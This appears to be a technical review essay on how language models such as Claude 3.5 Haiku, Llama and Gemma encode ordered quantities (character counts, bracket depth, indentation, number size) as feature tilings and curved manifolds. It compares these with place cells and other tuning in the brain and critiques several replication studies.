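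Other failures have simpler causes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as tennis that made the model write about other sports, and coffee features that had no visible effect until the steering strength reached 10 or more. Inaccurate labels and poorly chosen strengths could cause these failures even if every concept were a single ray. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that steering with sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

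A more direct test would use a variable whose tiles are already known. Researchers could change the temperature in a Llama prompt first with a single heat feature, then by setting all the temperature features to their activations at the target temperature. If tiling makes steering brittle, the whole group should move the model's description smoothly from "cold" to "hot", while the single feature should not.

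## Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers in open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot examine its ten count features. They have looked for the same pattern in open models instead, first with character counts and then with other quantities whose values have a natural order.

### Character counts in open models

Sinii's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (January 2026) plots the curve for Llama 3.1 8B but has placeholder text where the findings should be. Sinii and Nikita Balagansky published the finished study at T-Tech in February, so the two count as one reproduction.

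T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the line breaks. Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78% of them correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20%. Pythia-410m got 64%, far more than the much larger GPT-2 XL, so T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than size.

The team used public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. At the layer where a linear probe best predicted the character count, they ranked features by how much their average activation varied with the count. Many of the top-ranked features had hill-shaped tuning curves, such as one in Llama that peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma that peaked near 69. Because the ranking did not select for smooth curves, the hills are more informative here than in the work of Gurnee and colleagues, which did.

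The peaks of the top 20 features covered almost the whole line in all three models. That includes GPT-2, which rarely broke lines correctly and had messier curves, so a spread of peaks is not enough to show that a model counts characters well.

The reproduction differs from the original in three ways:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Seven open models |
|---|---|---|
| Where a linear probe works well | After layer 1 | Best at layers 3 to 18 |
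| R² of the probe | 0.985 | 0.36 (GPT-2) to 0.87 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Components of the mean vectors | Six capture 95% of the variance | Three capture 94% to 98% (79% in GPT-2) |

Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. Gurnee and colleagues varied the line width, but every line in the T-Tech data had the same limit. A token 90 characters into a line always had 60 characters left, so a feature for one quantity would look like a feature for the other. Haiku computes the number of characters remaining after it computes the character count, and represents it in fewer dimensions. If the open-model probes picked up both quantities, that could explain the later layers and the smaller number of components.

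T-Tech also projected the mean vectors onto the space spanned by the selected features. In Llama and Gemma, the projected curve stayed close to the original. The test on Haiku was stricter because it rebuilt the curve from the features' activations, whereas a projection doesn't depend on whether each feature is active at the right counts.

The earlier study *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* found that features tile token positions in GPT-2 small. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and the study used an autoencoder trained on these sums for texts of up to 128 tokens. About 50 of the autoencoder's 24,576 features responded to position, most of them to a range of positions. GPT-2 has a separate vector for every position, so the division into ranges must come from the autoencoder.

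### Four tasks in Gemma and Qwen

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (July 2026), Saksham Bassi and Sharvi Tomar studied bracket depth, Python indentation, position in a Markdown table, and the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. Half of the bracket data was synthetic and half was real code. They used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, but the feature results cover only the Gemma models because Qwen3-4B had no public autoencoder.

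Each Gemma dictionary had 16,000 features. Bassi and Tomar kept features active on more than 5% of tokens, then took the 20 whose average activation varied most between values. They called a feature selective if the peak of its tuning curve was more than three times the curve's mean, and monotonic if the curve only rose or only fell, with some tolerance. The feature counts below come from the layer with the most selective features in each Gemma model.

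| Quantity | Values | Components for 90% of variance | Score on held-out data | Selective, out of 20 (2B / 9B) | Monotonic, out of 20 (2B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% | 15 / 9 | 4 / 5 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–99.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% | 7 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% | 8 / 10 | 2 / 1 |
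| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 12 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

The component counts for Qwen are doubtful. In at least one of its layers, a single component captures 95% or more of the variance for brackets, indentation, rows and numbers. It would be odd for four unrelated quantities all to have nearly one-dimensional representations. A few unusually large activations, which are common in language models, could produce the same result.

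Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column have one-dimensional manifolds with "place-cell feature tiling" in all three models. Their evidence for the tiling comes only from brackets in the two Gemma models, because they report no feature results for columns and had no dictionary for Qwen.

### What the two criteria can detect

Neither criterion tests directly for tiling. Selectivity measures how narrow a tuning curve is, but not whether neighbouring features overlap or together cover the range. In Gemma-2-9B, more features are selective for numbers than for brackets, even though brackets are the paper's best example of tiling and numbers are its clearest exception.

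The threshold also limits how many values a selective feature can cover, and this limit depends on the quantity. Suppose the mean is an average over the values, and a feature is equally active at m of V values and inactive at the rest, so that its peak is V/m times its mean. The feature is then selective if it covers at most three of 11 bracket depths, or only one of six indentation levels.

A typical overlapping tile would therefore fail the test for indentation. If it is fully active at level 2 and half active at levels 1 and 3, its peak is exactly three times its mean, which is not enough. A similar tile at the edge, fully active at level 0 and half active at level 1, reaches four times its mean and passes. Bassi and Tomar found that indentation features favour level 0, but features at the ends of the range also pass the test more easily.

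In a perfect tiling, only the features at the two ends would be monotonic, because all the others rise and then fall. Monotonic features are therefore not evidence of tiling, and their absence for numbers is compatible with it. The erratic tuning curves for numbers are better evidence against tiling.

### Does bracket depth have tiles?

The paper shows three bracket features from layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. One is active only at depth 0, one rises steadily with depth, and one peaks at the maximum depth. None peaks in the middle of the range, whereas most place cells on a track peak somewhere between its ends. Bassi and Tomar mention features that peak at specific depths, but these three could equally represent "outside brackets", "more brackets" and "very deep".

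The depth-0 feature, number 9213, may not be specific to brackets. A feature with the same number also ranks among the top 20 for other tasks, where it responds to the value 0. Bassi and Tomar think it marks the beginning of a structure.

The mean vectors have the same problem. Depth 0 has a direction of its own, while the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A single outlier like this can make a set of points look one-dimensional. Suppose depth 0 lies 1 unit from the average of the other ten depths, and those ten lie 0.1 units from that average in random directions. One component then captures 90% of the variance, even though the ten depths are in no order.

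The deeper levels could still differ in small, orderly ways. Mean vectors usually share a large common part, which pushes their cosine similarities close to 1. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that in two larger models the mean vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts, yet a linear probe could recover the count.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found that zero also stands apart in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The digit 0 lay far from the digits 1 to 9 along the first component, and the order of the digits appeared on the second. A similar check of the later components for brackets, with depth 0 left out, would show whether the other depths are in order.

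Even if they are, the result would not replicate Haiku's count curve, which bends through six dimensions. A manifold with 90% of its variance on one component is close to a straight line. Bassi and Tomar count the dimensions that the mean vectors occupy, and by that measure Haiku's curve would belong with the higher-dimensional cases.

The probes add little support for fine distinctions between depths. They reached at least 99% accuracy on the training data but only 53% to 57% on held-out data. High training accuracy is easy to achieve here because a linear classifier can usually separate two arbitrary groups if there are fewer than two points per dimension. Each activation vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), so that limit is 4,608 points, and the probes had 4,000 training tokens.

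The held-out score is well above the 9% expected from picking one of the 11 depths at random. But shallow brackets are probably much more common in real code, so always guessing the most common depth could also beat 9%. On the other hand, a guess of 6 for a depth of 7 counts as completely wrong when measuring accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how large the errors were.

The evidence indicates that the Gemma models distinguish depth 0 from other depths and contain some information about how deep a token is, but it does not establish that their features tile depths 1 to 10.

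A model may not need tiles for such a short range. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model trained to have few nonzero weights. To track the depth of nested lists, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to one entry of the residual stream, whose size represents the depth. A dictionary could describe this with one feature whose activation rises with depth, like the one in Gemma.

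### Better evidence from tables

The evidence for tiling in tables is stronger in Haiku than in Gemma. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues report families of features that respond to particular rows or columns of Markdown tables. On larger synthetic tables, the row and column indices also lie on curves with the ringing seen in character counts. The Gemma results do not combine specialised features with a rippled curve in this way, but the Haiku observations are brief and include no interventions. Gurnee and colleagues also found overlapping features for short, medium and long tokens.

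In Gemma, the top features for table rows mainly distinguish row 0 from the others. The difference from Haiku could come from the model, the dictionary or how the researchers selected features. Haiku's dictionary was more than 600 times as large as the Gemma dictionaries.

### Why numbers look disordered

Language models can represent size in an orderly way even though the tuning curves are erratic. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five fixed sentences and averaged the activity for each number. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distances between these averages had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms. Mistral-7B-Instruct also had logarithmic geometry in every tested layer in the second half of the network.

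Varied text makes this order harder to find. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number. In Mistral-7B, the R² was above 0.998 on synthetic prompts but only 0.51 on scientific papers. Bassi and Tomar obtained similar values, 0.54 and 0.55, for the Gemma models on web text. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may represent numbers with different roles, such as dates and measurements, in different subspaces.

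Tokenization could also blur the results. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so its activations at the 4 in 4,582 cannot depend on how many digits follow. Yuchi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the last token of each number. Bassi and Tomar do not specify which digits they used. If they included early digits, some labels depended on digits the model had not yet processed.

The activity filter may also have removed some tiles. A feature that responds only to nine-digit numbers would probably be active on fewer than 5% of the sampled tokens, so the filter would have excluded it.

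Bassi and Tomar contrast their result with that of Heinzerling and Inui (2024). *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* reports directions in Llama 2 13B along which quantities such as birth years increase. The two results are compatible, because a quantity can increase steadily along a direction while its features each rise and fall in activation, as happens with the character count in Haiku.

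### Can a single token reveal the value?

Bassi and Tomar explain the differences between tasks by local computability, meaning whether a token's identity reveals the value. They argue that it does for bracket depth and table column, whose mean vectors are already orderly at the embedding layer. For indentation and table rows, attention heads must combine information from several positions, which adds dimensions. The size of a number depends on its meaning, which leaves no clean manifold. They call this taxonomy tentative because it rests on only four tasks.

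Bracket depth does not fit the explanation well, because identical brackets can leave different depths. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) defines depth as the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far. In a string of three opening brackets followed by three closing brackets, the first closing bracket leaves a depth of 2 and the last leaves a depth of 0. Table columns don't fit well either, because the same separator marks every column.

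Depth can still correlate with token identity, which may explain the early order. Gemma's embeddings contain no information about position, so the average embedding at each depth reflects only which tokens tend to occur there. Code outside all brackets has a different mix of tokens from code inside them, which could make depth 0 stand out before the model has computed depth. Bassi and Tomar attribute the probes' poor accuracy on held-out data to such correlations.

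Character counting is a further counterexample. A token does not reveal how far along the line it is, yet T-Tech found hill-shaped features for the count in Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in the four-task study. (Its feature numbers run above 124,000, so that dictionary was at least seven times as large, which may have helped.)

Bassi and Tomar calculated a twist score to find out whether attention heads build the other manifolds. It measures how much a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between the mean vectors. The highest score was 0.13 for brackets and 0.80 for indentation, both in Qwen. However, Haiku's boundary heads rotate one curve relative to another. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and would have a twist score of zero, so the score cannot show whether a model uses Haiku's method.

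### What the patching shows

Bassi and Tomar also replaced a token's activity along the three leading components of the mean vectors with that of a token with a different value. They then checked whether the probe still predicted the original value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell from 93% to 43%. Replacing activity along three random directions changed accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

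This shows that much of the information the probe uses lies in those three directions. But some of it lies elsewhere, or the probe would have followed the new value almost every time. The random control is weak, because three random directions out of 2,304 contain only about 0.13% of the variance on average. Three directions with high variance but no connection to indentation would have been a stronger control.

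The test does not show that the model uses these directions to produce its output. In the workshop abstract of *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar write that patching "causally confirms" that the subspaces carry relevant information, but in the full paper they say they did not test the effect on the text the model generates. Heinzerling and Inui did test the effect on output. When they shifted activations in Llama 2 13B along a birth-year direction, the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year changed from 1902 to later years.

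A clear geometric pattern can also have little effect on behaviour. Cacioli shifted activity along a direction for numerical size while Llama compared two quantities. This affected the comparison about four times as much as random shifts did in early layers, where the logarithmic geometry was weakest, but only 1.2 times as much in later layers, where it was strongest.

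## How well the comparison with place cells fits

The studies of Haiku and Gemma both compare their features to place cells. Gurnee and colleagues extend the comparison to neurons tuned to boundaries and to numbers, but add that "the analogies are not perfect". Several resemblances are close. The largest difference is that researchers record place cells directly but infer dictionary features with a method that rewards sparsity.

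### Local and overlapping ranges

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971 in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. They described eight neurons that fired mainly or only when a rat was in one part of a platform and facing a particular way (Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues, 2018, *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*). According to *The human hippocampus beyond the cognitive map*, they sampled 76 neurons in total, and half of the eight also needed a suitable stimulus, such as a firm restraining grip.

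A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. Cells with overlapping fields tend to fire together, and Latuske and colleagues describe each such group as an ensemble that encodes the animal's position. Haiku's count features match this well, since neighbouring features are active together and jointly indicate the count.

Local tuning is common elsewhere in the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex of cats that respond most to a bar or edge at one orientation and less as it rotates away from that orientation. The curve neurons of InceptionV1 match these cells more closely than any dictionary feature does, because they are units of the network itself.

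Place cells are typically described as having a single field, which may be partly because of recording in small enclosures. Park, Dvorak and Fenton (2011), in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus*, recorded from rats in a cylinder 76 centimetres across and in a box with 5.6 times the area. In CA1, a region of the hippocampus, 61% of the cells active in the cylinder had a single field, compared with 18% in the box, where cells had an average of 5.9 irregularly spaced fields.

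The method may have inflated the increase. Any patch of at least nine connected pixels where the cell fired at all counted as a field, and the sessions in the box lasted an hour instead of 15 minutes, leaving more time for stray spikes.

Each of the ten count features has one activation range, but the lines were at most 150 characters long. A long, narrow track is probably a better comparison than a box, because position along it is one-dimensional, like the count. Park and colleagues cite a study on an 18-metre track in which cells in the CA3 region of the hippocampus tended to have one field each. Testing Haiku on lines of a thousand characters would show whether each feature still has a single range or activates over several.

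### Distance from a boundary

Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features that detect when a line is about to end to boundary cells. They cite Solstad and colleagues (2008) on border cells in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Border cells fire when an animal is close to a wall, as *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* explains.

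Boundary vector cells are a better match. These neurons fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from a wall. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields in adulthood* applies the same analysis to boundary-driven cells in the entorhinal cortex and in the subiculum, a neighbouring region. The entorhinal cells preferred positions near walls, while the subiculum cells covered a broader range of distances. Haiku's boundary features likewise have different preferred distances from the end of the line.

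However, a rat can see or touch the wall, whereas Haiku has to infer the limit from earlier lines.

### Why the ranges widen

People and animals judge large numbers less precisely than small ones. Under Weber's law, the typical error grows in proportion to the number, so telling 40 from 50 is about as hard as telling 4 from 5.

*The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law* (Stanislas Dehaene, 2003) discusses a possible neural basis for the law. Neurons in monkeys that respond to a preferred number of items have wider tuning curves at higher numbers, but the widths are roughly equal on a logarithmic scale.

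Piazza and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern in human brain scans. After people had seen many displays with the same number of dots, part of the parietal cortex responded more strongly to a new number, and the increase depended on the ratio between the two numbers. A scan combines the activity of many neurons, so these tuning curves are also inferred rather than recorded from single cells.

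Place fields can widen too. *Self-supervised learning of scale-invariant neural representations of space and time* (Alipour, James and colleagues) describes evidence that they grow with distance from a boundary when animals seem to track their own movement instead of relying on sight. Haiku faces a similar situation in the middle of a line, where it adds up token lengths with no landmark to correct its estimate.

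In a strictly logarithmic code, each tuning curve's width is proportional to the value at which it peaks, and the peaks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Haiku's features probably do not fit this pattern. Two of them have approximate ranges of 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, with centres that differ by a factor of 1.22. If every centre were 1.22 times the previous one, covering the counts from 5 to 150 would take about 18 features, but Gurnee and colleagues found ten. In a logarithmic code, the second range would also be about 24 characters wide instead of 20. The ranges are too rough for a firm conclusion, but Gurnee and colleagues also describe the widening as slow.

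If the ranges widen because independent token errors add up, their width should double between counts of 25 and 100, whereas under Weber's law it should quadruple.

How often each count occurs could also matter. Every line passes through the low counts, but only long lines reach the high ones, and training can favor dividing common values more finely. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, found this effect with sound. The units' ranges covered the frequencies evenly when all were equally common in training, but clustered around those near 45 Hz when these were more common. Training a dictionary on text in which every count is equally common would show how much of Haiku's widening remains.

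### Decoding a position from many cells

Each location activates a few dozen place cells, according to *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, and researchers can estimate the animal's position from their joint activity. If cells have several fields, one cell's activity isn't enough to identify the position. Suppose one cell has fields at 20 and 80 centimetres along a track, and another at 20 and 50. If both fire, the animal is probably at 20. But averaging the centres of all four fields gives 42.5, where neither cell has a field.

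Count features have to be read together for a different reason. Each has a single range, but its activation can be the same on either side of its peak. A neighbouring feature's activity shows which side the count is on.

How wide the tuning curves should be depends on how many dimensions the population encodes. Zhang and Sejnowski worked this out in *Neuronal Tuning: To Sharpen or Broaden?* (1999) using Fisher information, J, which limits precision: no unbiased estimate can have a typical error smaller than 1/√J. Take neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves of width σ, spread evenly over a variable with D dimensions, whose spikes vary randomly and independently (a Poisson process). The information about each dimension is then

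J = (2π)^(D/2) η r T σ^(D−2),

where η is the density of neurons, r their peak firing rate and T the length of the observation. Narrower curves have steeper slopes, so each active neuron provides more information, in proportion to 1/σ². But fewer neurons are active, in proportion to σ^D.

In one dimension, halving the width of the tuning curves doubles the information and reduces the smallest possible error by 29%. In two dimensions, the width makes no difference, and in three or more, wider curves are better. The curves also have to be wide enough to overlap, because a value in a gap between them would activate no neuron.

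A character count has one dimension, so the formula would favour narrow tuning if neurons of this kind encoded it. But the encoder computes all the count features from the same activation vector, so they share any error in Haiku's estimate and are not separate noisy measurements. Replacing each feature with two narrower ones cannot add information that the vector lacks.

Combining the activity of many neurons averages out their independent noise, but features computed from one vector have no such noise. This difference may help explain why two active features are enough for most counts, while a few dozen place cells fire at each location.

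Place cells also differ from the count features in that they send spikes to other neurons. No part of Haiku receives the count features' activations, because the crosscoder is a separate model and Haiku's attention heads use the residual stream directly.

### Periodic responses

Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places in an environment. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005) describes these places as forming a grid of equilateral triangles. A single grid cell therefore leaves the position ambiguous, but cells with different spacings can narrow it down together. In Llama 3.1 8B, features for the last digit of a year are similarly ambiguous because they repeat every ten years, and decade features resolve the ambiguity. However, this repetition probably comes from how the tokenizer splits numbers, whereas a plain floor has no repeating marks that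 could cause a grid pattern.

The curve that represents the count in Haiku is a better parallel. Some models discussed in *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* build place fields by adding grid patterns with different spacings, which reinforce each other at one place and mostly cancel elsewhere. A feature can produce a local activation range from a rippled curve in the same way.

Take the hypothetical curve from the first section, which winds around three circles once, twice and three times over 150 counts. If a feature's encoder direction points to one count, its score at a count Δ characters away is

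(cos(2πΔ/150) + cos(4πΔ/150) + cos(6πΔ/150)) / 3.

The score is 1 at Δ = 0 and falls to zero about 19 characters away on either side. Beyond that, it never rises above 0.02, so a threshold of 0.02 leaves a single activation range about 37 characters wide, built entirely from periodic components.

The brain may not depend on this mechanism. *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* reports that place cells appear to function independently of grid cells, and that boundary vector cells may provide their key input. Count features depend more on their curve, because their encoders would lose most of their information about the count if researchers removed the count subspace from the residual stream.

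### Changes with context

Place cells can remap, meaning that their fields change when the animal's surroundings change. In global remapping, for example between a circular and a rectangular enclosure, a different subset of cells becomes active, and cells active in both enclosures have unrelated fields in the two. *Grid cells and cortical representation* (Moser, Roudi and colleagues, 2014) includes this lack of a relationship in its definition of a place cell.

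Smaller changes have milder effects. In one experiment that Latuske and colleagues describe, rats foraged in a box that was black or white and smelled of lemon or vanilla. A few cells kept their fields in all four combinations, and others responded to a change of colour or odour alone. Most changed in more complicated ways, such as having a field in only one combination. In another experiment, changing the colour or shape of the enclosure left the fields in place but altered how strongly the cells fired within them, which is called rate remapping.

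Some of Haiku's count features cover the same counts but respond most strongly at different line widths, which resembles rate remapping. Global remapping would be a far larger change. A different set of features would be active 40 characters into a line of code than 40 characters into a line of prose, and any feature active in both kinds of text would cover unrelated ranges of counts in the two.

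A dictionary is unlikely to show the second part of this pattern, because each feature has one fixed decoder direction. The same feature could represent a count of 40 in prose and 90 in code only if Haiku used similar directions for those two counts. If Haiku used separate maps for prose and code, they would more likely appear as two families of features.

A dictionary feature is expected to be more consistent than a place cell. Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, and a place cell with unrelated fields in different rooms would fit that definition.

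Haiku's features match place cells more closely when only the size of the space changes. O'Keefe and Burgess trained rats in a rectangular box and then changed its length or width. The place fields often stretched or shrank with the box, but most stayed at a fixed distance from one wall. Similarly, when the line width changes, Haiku's count features still activate at a fixed distance from the start of the line, and its boundary features at a fixed distance from the end.

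Remapping can also develop through experience. One cell described in Latuske and colleagues' review had the same field in a square and a circular enclosure for 19 recording days before its fields began to differ. The weights of a trained language model stay fixed during use, so changes in its activity can come only from the text.

### Does sparsity create the resemblance?

Place-like tuning can appear in an artificial network simply because training rewards sparse activity. Amil and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on images from four simulated environments. They trained some only to reconstruct the images, and in others they also pushed the units towards uncorrelated activity and equal contributions.

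With this extra term, most units developed one or two place fields, whereas many were active almost everywhere without it. A linear decoder recovered the position equally well from both kinds of autoencoder. Local tuning therefore shows that a network arranges its information about a variable differently, not that it has more of it.

The units also developed place fields in environments that had not appeared in their training images. This suggests that the fields were a general result of encoding images sparsely and did not require learning a map of each environment.

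*Time Makes Space* describes a recurrent autoencoder, which feeds its activity back into itself, trained to reconstruct noisy and incomplete sensory experiences. When its total activity was limited, it too developed place fields, with several per unit in large spaces and separate maps for different rooms. The researchers argue that the fields arise because experience is continuous over time as an agent moves. But Amil and colleagues obtained place fields from images in shuffled order, so continuity over time does not seem to be necessary. Both models constrained activity and had inputs that changed with position.

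Sengupta and colleagues (2018) gave a mathematical reason for local tuning in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*. Their networks have non-negative outputs and are optimized to give similar outputs to similar inputs and dissimilar outputs to dissimilar inputs. Similarity between outputs is measured by their inner product, which can't be negative when the outputs are non-negative, and is zero only when no unit is active in both.

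Different units must therefore be active at distant points on a manifold, so each unit covers only part of it. Sengupta and colleagues proved that the optimal solutions for symmetric manifolds, such as circles, have local ranges. Amil and colleagues' sparse autoencoders also developed local ranges while disrupting the similarity between inputs, so such ranges can arise without preserving similarity.

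These models undermine place-like features as evidence that Haiku contains place-like units, because the dictionary could have created the tuning. They also offer an explanation for the resemblance. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and every spike uses energy, so the brain has constraints similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Local, overlapping ranges represent a continuous variable efficiently under such constraints. But the brain's constraints apply to the neurons that do the computation, while those in the study of Haiku apply to a separate model that researchers trained afterwards.

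Sparsity does not explain the curve itself, because Gurnee and colleagues found it in the average activations without using the dictionary. A useful control would be to train a dictionary on a copy of the network with random weights. Any count features that appeared there could not come from a learned counting method.

Sparsity also does not explain every property of biological tuning. Alipour and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 100 simulated cells whose activity decayed with distance at different rates. Place fields that widened in proportion to distance emerged especially when each unit connected only to nearby cells and all units shared the same connection weights. The animal's speed also had to control the rate of decay, and feeding in speed as an ordinary input did not work. A crosscoder has no such constraints, so the widening in Haiku more likely comes from the model's activations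 or from how often each count occurs.

### Comparing neurons with neurons

A fairer comparison would be between place cells and the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron's output therefore has the same form as a dictionary feature's, but the neuron is part of the network itself.

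Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata challenges that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in late 2026, and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single function.

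In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion to their second post, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can still be active for unrelated reasons at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in passages about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer.

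Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This finding makes it more practical to look for tiling in the neurons themselves, but it does not show that tiling exists there, because a neuron can have one clear function without responding to one interval of a continuous variable.

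Haiku's character count may also be a poor place to look for MLP neurons that divide a quantity into ranges, because attention heads affect the count's representation four times as much as MLPs do. MLP neurons may not divide the count at all. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress concepts into shared dimensions in the residual stream, but not in MLP neurons. If that is right, the residual stream, where the count curve lies, would still need a dictionary even if MLP neurons were interpretable.

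Weak activations are another difficulty. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. In a tiling, however, the weaker of two active neighbours helps specify values between their peaks, so removing it would shift the represented value towards the stronger neighbour's peak. The average loss over ordinary text could fail to show this error, because few predictions depend on the exact value of any one variable.

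The sparsity result also depends on whether it is measured by the share of neurons or by their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

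Researchers could look for place-like neurons by plotting MLP activations against the character count in an open model that breaks lines well, such as Gemma-2-9B. They could then switch off neurons that respond most strongly to a narrow range of counts and check whether line-breaking fails mainly within that range. Neurons that passed both tests would be much closer to place cells than dictionary features are.

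## What the number of features says about compression

Four numbers describe the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku: 150 values, ten features, six dimensions and one intrinsic dimension. They measure different things, and the number of features is the least direct evidence of what the network does.

### Four numbers for one count

| Number | What it counts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Values of the character count | The longest lines in the synthetic text |
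| 10 | Features whose average activity varies smoothly with the count | The network, the dictionary and the selection of features |
| 6 | Principal components that capture 95% of the variance among the mean vectors | The network and the 95% cut-off |
| 1 | Coordinates that specify a position on the curve | The variable and the network |

The researchers chose the number 150. Wrapping the text at up to 200 characters would have given 200 values without any change to Haiku.

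The six dimensions are a property of the network, but the exact number depends on how much of the variance one wants to capture. Gurnee and colleagues also analysed the weights of their 150 logistic probes and found that six components capture only 82% of the variance. Most of the curve lies in six dimensions, and smaller parts extend into others.

The intrinsic dimension is 1 because the count alone specifies a position on the curve. Averaging guarantees part of this result, since it gives each count one mean vector, and a single number would label all of these vectors even if the network had scattered them at random. The evidence for a curve is that neighbouring counts have similar vectors.

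Using six dimensions instead of 150 orthogonal ones is compression by the network. The ten features play no part in that saving.

### Why few dimensions cause ringing

Ringing is a side effect of squeezing many values into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain it with Fourier analysis, which represents a repeating pattern as a sum of waves. They start with points on a circle, where each point's vector would ideally resemble those of its near neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others. A plot of similarity against the angle between two points would then have a narrow peak and be zero everywhere else.

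That pattern is the sum of a constant, a wave that rises and falls once around the circle (cos θ), a wave that rises and falls twice (cos 2θ), and so on. The constant takes up one dimension and each wave takes up two. With few dimensions, the best approximation keeps only the waves with the largest coefficients, which for a narrow peak are the slow ones. The pattern is flat away from the peak because the slow and fast waves cancel there, so removing the fast waves leaves ripples.

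Five dimensions have room for the constant and the two slowest waves. For a very narrow peak, the coefficients are almost equal, and the similarity, scaled to 1 at θ = 0, is

s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

The similarity between two points' vectors falls from 1 to 0 as the points move from 0 to 72 degrees apart. It reaches its lowest value, −0.25, at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Points on opposite sides of the circle therefore have more similar vectors than points 104 degrees apart, although nothing about the variable makes them more alike.

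Extra dimensions add faster waves, which narrow the similarity peak. By the same formula, the similarity first reaches zero at 120 degrees in three dimensions, 72 in five and 51 in seven. Neighbouring values also move further apart: a small turn of θ radians moves the vector by 0.82θ in three dimensions, 1.41θ in five and 2θ in seven. Finer resolution on a circle of fixed size therefore requires more dimensions.

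In Haiku's early layers, sharpness and ringing increase together. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity between probe vectors peaks more narrowly around each count, and the secondary rings get higher. The ringing does little harm where attention heads compare counts, because the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, gives weak secondary matches little influence.

Ripples also appear in a simulation that does not use Fourier analysis. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on the surface of a sphere, in a space of three to eight dimensions, and numbered them in a ring. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side of the ring and repels the rest, and friction slows the points until they settle. In six dimensions they settle along a rippled curve, and the table of their similarities shows two rings.

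Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction makes the curve bend more and increases the ringing. With more points and a relatively narrower zone, the curve nearly fills the space. In three dimensions, it looks like the seam of a baseball, much like the curves in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*.

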